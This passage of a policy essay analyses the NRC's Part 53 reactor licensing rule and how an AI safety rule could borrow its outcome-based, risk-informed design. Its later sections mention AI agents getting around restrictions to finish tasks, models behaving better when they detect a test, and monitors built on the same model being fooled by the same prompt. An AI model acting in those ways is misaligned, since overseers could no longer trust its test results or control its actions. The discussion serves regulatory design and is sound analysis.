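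*As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) raises the worry that doses could creep up towards the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the limits were not changing and that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". The NRC also expects the remaining standards and industry practice to hold doses down. But a fixed limit gives an operator comfortably under it no reason to go lower. ALARA was meant to provide that reason, although "reasonable" is hard to enforce evenly. The proposal was still pending in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

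### How much of the old rulebook should stay?

The Breakthrough Institute said the 2022 draft was twice as long as either legacy framework, and accused the staff of pasting in old rules and adding new ones. The commissioners accepted some of this criticism. They told the staff to use the existing quality assurance appendix instead of a near-identical copy, and removed a new "facility safety program".

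After the formal proposal, NEI asked the NRC to delete most of the design requirements in section 53.440 as duplicates. The agency kept most of them, including those on fire, chemical hazards and long-term cooling, but narrowed several. For example, only safety-related equipment must now follow codes and standards that the NRC accepts.

The NRC's most striking deletion from the proposed Part 53 was a requirement to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. Designers of new reactors have had to do this since 2009. The NRC reasoned that aviation security had improved since then and that the requirement's main benefit in 2009 had been "improvement in knowledge". A Part 53 applicant would gain much of that knowledge anyway by analysing a wide range of accidents.

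The last step in that argument is weaker than the rest. The NRC acknowledged that the range of accidents consists of unplanned events. A deliberate crash has no failure rate for a PRA to use, so the agency relies on its separate security rules to cover that case. Those rules are also lighter for some Part 53 plants. According to Facemire, a plant is exempt from the security requirements if attackers could not cause a release above the 25 rem values and its safety does not depend on any active protective measure.

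The NRC kept its defense-in-depth requirement, section 53.250, which NEI wanted deleted because Parts 50 and 52 have no such section. The NRC replied that those parts achieve layered protection through their prescriptive rules, so a framework without those rules has to require the layers explicitly. It did add the word "exclusively" to the ban on relying on a single feature. The Breakthrough Institute still objects that a reactor with strong natural safety characteristics may need extra layers that barely reduce its risk. That burden is real, but the NRC has the better case while these designs have so little operating history.

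By 2026, the institute that had told the NRC to start again was calling Part 53 "viable", though it considered the rule a hybrid of old and new approaches. Facemire's assessment for NEI was "mostly positive". Industry got most of what it had asked for on PRA, ALARA and siting. Safety critics got much less, and the NRC did not change the text in response to the Union of Concerned Scientists' objection to the risk measure.

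### Has anyone used it?

There is no clear public record of a completed Part 53 application by early December 2026. Tomorrow's World Today reports that AMPERA, a start-up with a thorium microreactor, praised Part 53 and told the NRC in February that it intended to begin the licensing process. Companies have an incentive to go first because the ADVANCE Act offers an award to cover the licensing costs of the first applicant to complete the Part 53 process.

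TerraPower received a construction permit in 2026 for its sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. It had applied under Part 50 in March 2024, seven months before the NRC published the Part 53 proposal, but some accounts wrongly credit Part 53 with the permit.

X-energy's gas-cooled reactors in Texas also went through Part 50. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) for the project, completed in October, found that the application met the applicable requirements and recommended that the commissioners make the safety findings needed for a permit. The agency had planned an 18-month review, compared with 36 months for a typical construction permit. According to Utility Dive, X-energy partly credited a thorough application and talks with the NRC since 2018. So a reactor without water cooling can get a fast review under the old rules, at least if its developer spends years preparing. This case is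 therefore a better baseline than the 36-month figure for judging any future claim that Part 53 saves time.

In 2024, the NRC forecast that Part 53 would save industry and the agency a combined net $53.6 million to $68.2 million per applicant, Utility Dive reported. The analysis behind the proposed rule assumed a single applicant. For the final rule, the NRC assumed more applicants and concluded that the benefits would probably exceed the costs by a wide margin, a conclusion that depends on companies choosing to apply.

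Their other choices are multiplying:

- **Parts 50 and 52.** Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a 553-page proposal to modernise the older routes. It resembles the first of the commissioners' options for Framework B.
- **Part 57.** In May 2026 the NRC proposed a separate rule for microreactors and others with similarly low risk. Facemire's summary gives entry limits of 1 rem outside the plant's restricted area and 10 tonnes of fuel, with no PRA. An applicant could rely on one worst-case accident, the approach that the NRC had refused to accept for Part 53 two months earlier. NEI expects a first review to take six to nine months. The rule was still a proposal in October.

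The two decisions on worst-case accidents are compatible if the entry limits keep the worst case small, because relying on a single bounding analysis is then much safer. But Part 57 would also draw away from Part 53 many of the simple reactors whose developers had argued hardest over its use of PRA.

The NRC has already amended Part 53 once. A rule it finalised in October 2026, after receiving 136 submissions, lets applicants under Parts 50, 52 and 53 use evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised and tested. Applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and identify how their design, site or hazards differ from those of the tested reactor, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The Breakthrough Institute reports that a Part 53 applicant can reuse technical information from the NRC's own approvals under Parts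 50 and 52 but may not directly reference those approvals, so a developer may now find it easier to cite another department's decision than an earlier one by the NRC.

### Is the regulator still independent?

The strength of Part 53 depends on the people at the NRC who apply it, because the risk objective in section 53.220 has to be "acceptable to" the agency. Under section 50.46, by contrast, an outsider can check whether a calculated temperature is below 2,200 °F.

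The White House has gained influence over the NRC. An executive order of February 2025 extended presidential supervision to independent agencies, and one commenter on Part 53 argued that this conflicted with the Supreme Court precedent then in force. The NRC replied that it would take "all appropriate steps" to follow the processes in such orders. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, who had chaired the commission when it approved Framework A with changes and rejected Framework B.

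The month before, Executive Order 14300 had directed the NRC to reconsider ALARA, and the agency proposed abolishing it in mid-2026. The NRC cited global competition in energy-intensive technologies such as artificial intelligence as one reason for urgency. *Fission for Algorithms*, a November 2025 report by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf for the AI Now Institute, had warned about this kind of pressure, arguing that the drive to power AI was undermining nuclear regulation. The order specified which safety principle the NRC should reconsider before the agency had done its own review, though none of this proves that the NRC has approved an unsafe reactor.

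The same order says that when the Energy or War Department has tested a design, the NRC should look only at new risks. The NRC's October rule is more cautious because it requires the applicant to explain how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC regulations. How much the staff re-examine in practice will depend on the first few cases.

Outside review is also narrower. The order cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires and confined its licensing reviews to truly novel or noteworthy issues. For X-energy's plant, the committee reviewed the "unique, novel, and noteworthy topics" and reported on 16 October 2026. For a new type of reactor, those topics may still cover most of what matters. The restriction will have more effect on later plants of the same type, where someone has to decide before the review whether anything about them is new.

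## Writing an AI rule on the same pattern

No AI bill, law or paper appears to name Part 53 as its model. People who look to the nuclear field for lessons about AI draw on its safety regulation in general or, more often, on the history of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and sorts them into four groups. Three cover the early history of the technology, international strategy, and treaties and institutions. Only the fourth, which is fairly new, covers domestic safety regulation, the kind of work the NRC does.

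Some of the proposals in that group come close to Part 53 anyway. By Hatz's account, Campos and colleagues (2025) are among those who want developers to settle acceptable levels of risk in advance. Wasil and colleagues (2024) had already proposed "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to show that its activities keep certain risks below set thresholds. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) are more doubtful in *When code isn't law*. They argue that nobody can directly analyse or audit a deep-learning system against regulations, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than from design. They would still keep an expert agency with licensing powers and add formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

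Other proposals borrow particular parts of the nuclear system. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the NRC's construction and operating permits as one of three models for approving AI releases. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) cites the NRC as a precedent for a new agency, though Sunstein doubts that Congress can still make such an agency independent of the President. The AI Now Institute report describes pressure on nuclear safety thresholds, which complicates all of these proposals because anyone who copies "nuclear standards" has to decide which year's standards to copy.

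Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Hatz lists the usual objections to them: software is intangible, changes faster and comes mostly from private companies. Those differences matter a great deal for treaties and inspections. They matter less for a method of drafting, though they affect some of its steps more than others.

### Which systems the rule covers

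Part 53 applies to plants that sustain nuclear fission, a physical process that an inspector can identify. AI has no such marker, so legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses the same threshold as SB 53.

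Compute is easy to count, and among similar models of the same generation it is a fair guide to capability. But thresholds based on compute or on parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) go out of date. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that the best model of 2021, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, and that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. King points out that the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms would be a reason to lower it.

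King's remedy is to allow changes in both directions and to add a second trigger, a high score on benchmarks that indicate a potential for catastrophe. That seems right, provided a large but harmless model can leave the regime quickly. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities.

### A unit of harm

Part 53 uses radiation dose as the one measure for every accident at every kind of reactor, because all reactors share the same hazard. AI systems could help someone make a pathogen, break into a power grid or deceive people on a large scale, and these harms have no common physical measure.

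Legislators have instead defined risk by the damage it could cause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) summarises SB 53's "catastrophic risk" as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That definition fits any architecture, but developers cannot directly test for it, because the number of deaths also depends on attackers, victims and emergency services. Even after an incident, it can be hard to tell how much an AI system contributed, and the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record that contribution.

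A drafter could add a criterion earlier in the chain of events that leads to harm. The 25 rem limit works this way, since it applies to the dose at a boundary and not to the cancers that might follow. For AI, the boundary could be the limit of what the developer and the customer have authorised, and the criterion could be that the system gains no access beyond it, which testers can observe. A criterion set too early in the chain could fit only some technologies, as section 50.46 did by limiting the temperature of zirconium tubes. Requiring a system to refuse harmful prompts would have the same problem, because the requirement fits only systems that take prompts. The access criterion fits any AI system that can act on a computer.

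### Listing what could go wrong

The NRC leaves deliberate attacks on reactors mainly to its security rules. An AI rule could not leave misuse to separate rules in the same way, because misuse is one of the main risks. It would also need to cover event sequences that begin with the system's own conduct, such as an agent getting around a restriction to finish a task.

It is hard to know when the list is complete. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that PRA relies on the assumption that people can broadly identify the ways a system may fail. That assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly in open-ended settings. There is no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, which is good enough for comparing two safeguards but can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

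*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers the most promising reply. Its assessors start with the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its "affordances" (what its surroundings let it do, such as use the internet) and the areas of life it could affect, rather than with the scenarios everyone already talks about. They trace paths forward from these to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. They also look for harm from both competence and incompetence, since a system that is good at chemistry poses different dangers from one that is bad at it.

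None of this depends on how the system works inside, so the method should carry over to new architectures. A regulator could also apply NEI's test of whether parties agree by having two teams draw up their lists separately. If the lists differed much, neither list would be ready.

### How often, and how anyone would know

According to Jackson and colleagues, Murray and colleagues (2025) have adapted frequency estimation to AI misuse. They take the historical frequency of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the harm it does, and ask experts how much a model with given benchmark scores would change each number. This gives a range for the expected damage per year.

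Most such models assume the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Correcting for such correlations quickly becomes unmanageable, because five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have 45. There is also no record to check the answers against, because the catastrophes in question have not happened.

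The hardest problem has no equivalent in a reactor, and it is that an AI model may recognise a test. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a system attempts some forbidden action less than once in 10,000 tasks. If testers run n independent trials and see no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so they need:

n = 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 trials

Running 30,000 trials is affordable for software, and probably much easier than testing a pump that many times. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Unlike a pump, which works the same way whether or not an engineer is watching, an AI system might behave better whenever it detects a test. In that case, running 30 million trials instead of 30,000 would add little evidence about how it behaves the rest of the time.

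Wisakanto and colleagues deal with the general lack of data by using bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities, and by requiring assessors to write down every assumption. That is sensible, but a band can also be wrong, so the testing problem remains. For a system's own misconduct, a rule could instead borrow from the design-basis accident and require the developer to assume that the misconduct happens and show that the other safeguards contain it. This is demanding and gives no credit for good behaviour, much like the NRC's abandoned AERI option. But a reactor developer has a better chance of measuring the probabilities that such an assumption replaces.

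### Grades, layers and updates

Unlike Part 53, which grades equipment, the FRONTIER Act grades companies by their revenue and development spending. As King describes it, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years must hire a licensed outside body, which judges every six months whether the developer's safety practices are adequate. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending needs only an auditor to confirm that it follows its own framework. King notes that a company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and so escape the top tier.

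*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would grade AI models by hazard. Federal agencies would set the hazard levels and the safeguards for each, following the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. This suits a safety rule better than grading companies by revenue, because revenue is a poor measure of what a company's model can do.

Grading the parts of an AI system, as Part 53 does for a reactor, is harder. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network does not divide into components with known failure rates. But the access controls, output filters, monitors and shutdown mechanisms around it are separate parts, and a developer could test most strictly the ones it relies on to meet the outcome criterion.

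The same pieces can serve as independent layers of protection. A former safety lead at OpenAI has called for "layers of redundancy" in releases of frontier models (Chen 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Mark and Scher suggest air-gapping (keeping a system off outside networks) and measures to stop a model from leaving the developer's servers. But AI safeguards can easily fail together. If the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other. A rule could count a second layer only after testers have tried it against attacks that beat the first. It could also require at least one layer, such as a network block, that doesn't depend on any model's output.

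The nuclear timetable fits AI worst when it comes to updates. A plant's owner must update its risk evaluation at least every five years, while an AI developer can retrain a model within weeks or give it a new tool without retraining it. Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow to keep up with such changes. But a single approval covering all later versions would soon provide little assurance.

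An AI rule could adapt the NRC's section 50.59 tests for changes to a plant. A developer could release an update without prior approval if it moved no event sequence into a higher frequency band, removed no layer of protection, and gave the system no new tools or class of users. Any other update would need approval. These tests would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer does not control what others do with it. The original analysis for such a model would have to cover the changes that other people are likely to make.

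### Two systems under one criterion

Suppose a rule says that catastrophic incidents to which an AI system contributes must have a total expected frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. Two companies sell agents that find and repair security flaws in business networks. (All the figures here are invented.)

The first agent is a large language model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The second is a planner. Its small neural network suggests actions, and a search program tries thousands of combinations on a simulated network before the planner acts on the real one. The planner took only 5 × 10^24 operations to train, but it needs a lot of computing power to run.

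Both developers have to analyse the case of a criminal who signs up as a customer and tries to attack a power grid. Say each company faces ten serious attempts a year. The language model refuses nine out of ten. A monitor misses 1 in 100 of the rest, and 1 in 200 of the attacks that get through ends in catastrophe:

10 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/200 = 1/20,000 per year

This sequence uses up half the allowance. Now suppose the monitor runs on the same language model, and therefore misses half of the attacks that have already fooled it:

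10 × 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/200 = 1/400 per year

That is 25 times the limit, so this developer's main task is to prove that the monitor and the model fail independently. It must also show that the model's good behavior in tests carries over to real networks, or that other safeguards would contain the model if it doesn't.

The planner has no training in refusing requests. Its developer relies on a gate that passes commands only to machines on an approved list, and customers must prove that they own a machine before it goes on the list. Criminals forge that proof successfully once in 50 attempts, and the staff who review new customers miss 1 in 100 of those forgeries. The planner is also the better attacker, so 1 in 50 of the attacks that get through ends in catastrophe:

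10 × 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1/25,000 per year

The gate is ordinary software, so the developer may be able to prove formally that it never passes a command to an unlisted machine. The ownership checks need different evidence, perhaps from people hired to try forgeries. The simulator is a bigger worry because a search program will find any plan that scores well, including plans that score well only because the simulation is wrong. Such a plan might shut down real equipment, so the developer would have to show that the simulator matches customers' networks closely enough, or keep the agent away from critical machines.

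The two companies submit very different evidence but have nearly the same risk on this sequence. Under a rule based only on training compute, the language model would be over all three thresholds and the planner under all three. The European Commission can designate some models below its threshold, but only general-purpose ones, and a planner that does one job might not qualify.

### Would another kind of rule need less measurement?

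A critic could fairly say that no real developer can supply numbers like these with any confidence. If nobody can measure the outcome, an outcome rule becomes a negotiation between the developer and the regulator. Critics make the same complaint about the risk measure in Part 53, which has no set numerical value. The alternatives may have this problem too.

An inspector can check compliance with a prescriptive rule, such as whether a developer ran a listed test or encrypted a model's weights. But King argues that technical standards written into law today would end up miscalibrated or irrelevant. The Breakthrough Institute makes the same point about reactors, comparing prescriptive rules to a requirement that every vehicle have four wheels, which would exclude motorcycles. A rule that required training in refusals would do little for the planner. Prescriptive rules work better for things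 that nearly every developer needs whatever the architecture, such as incident reporting, protection against theft and a way to shut the system down. Part 53 treats fire protection in much the same way.

The other option is management-based regulation, which requires a company to assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it. SB 53 largely takes this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the law leaves companies to design and disclose their risk management while government bodies check their claims. The paper defends the law by arguing that legislation should first generate evidence, because rules written too early may entrench ineffective policies and rules written too late leave people exposed. Management-based regulation suits any architecture, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

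The weakness is that a company can follow a poor plan perfectly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and allied organisations told Senate leaders in September 2026 that government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. King, who supports the FRONTIER Act, compares a compliance audit to glancing at a student's essay to see that it is complete and on topic, which is much quicker than judging its argument. For the largest developers, the bill also requires outside assessors to decide whether catastrophic risk has "acceptable mitigation". They can't decide that without some estimate of the risk, so the measurement problem remains.

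A general duty of care has the same gap. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). What is reasonable depends on how large the risk is. Calling such a duty "performance-based" can hide this. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes that the term has also been used for regulation by broad principle, but "take reasonable steps" sets no measurable result.

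So the objection is a good reason not to make a calculated frequency the only test for release, but a much weaker reason to leave out an outcome criterion altogether. Companies under SB 53 already have to assess catastrophic risk. If they also had to use the same definition of harm and the same frequency bands, and publish their assumptions, a reviewer could compare their plans and see where each company was guessing. Jackson and colleagues say that enforcing a threshold may call for conservative, upper-bound estimates, while rougher estimates can be enough to decide which safeguard to improve first.

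ARI's August 2026 policy framework reports that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". An outcome rule would replace these with published criteria, which developers could plan around more easily, even if they were rough.
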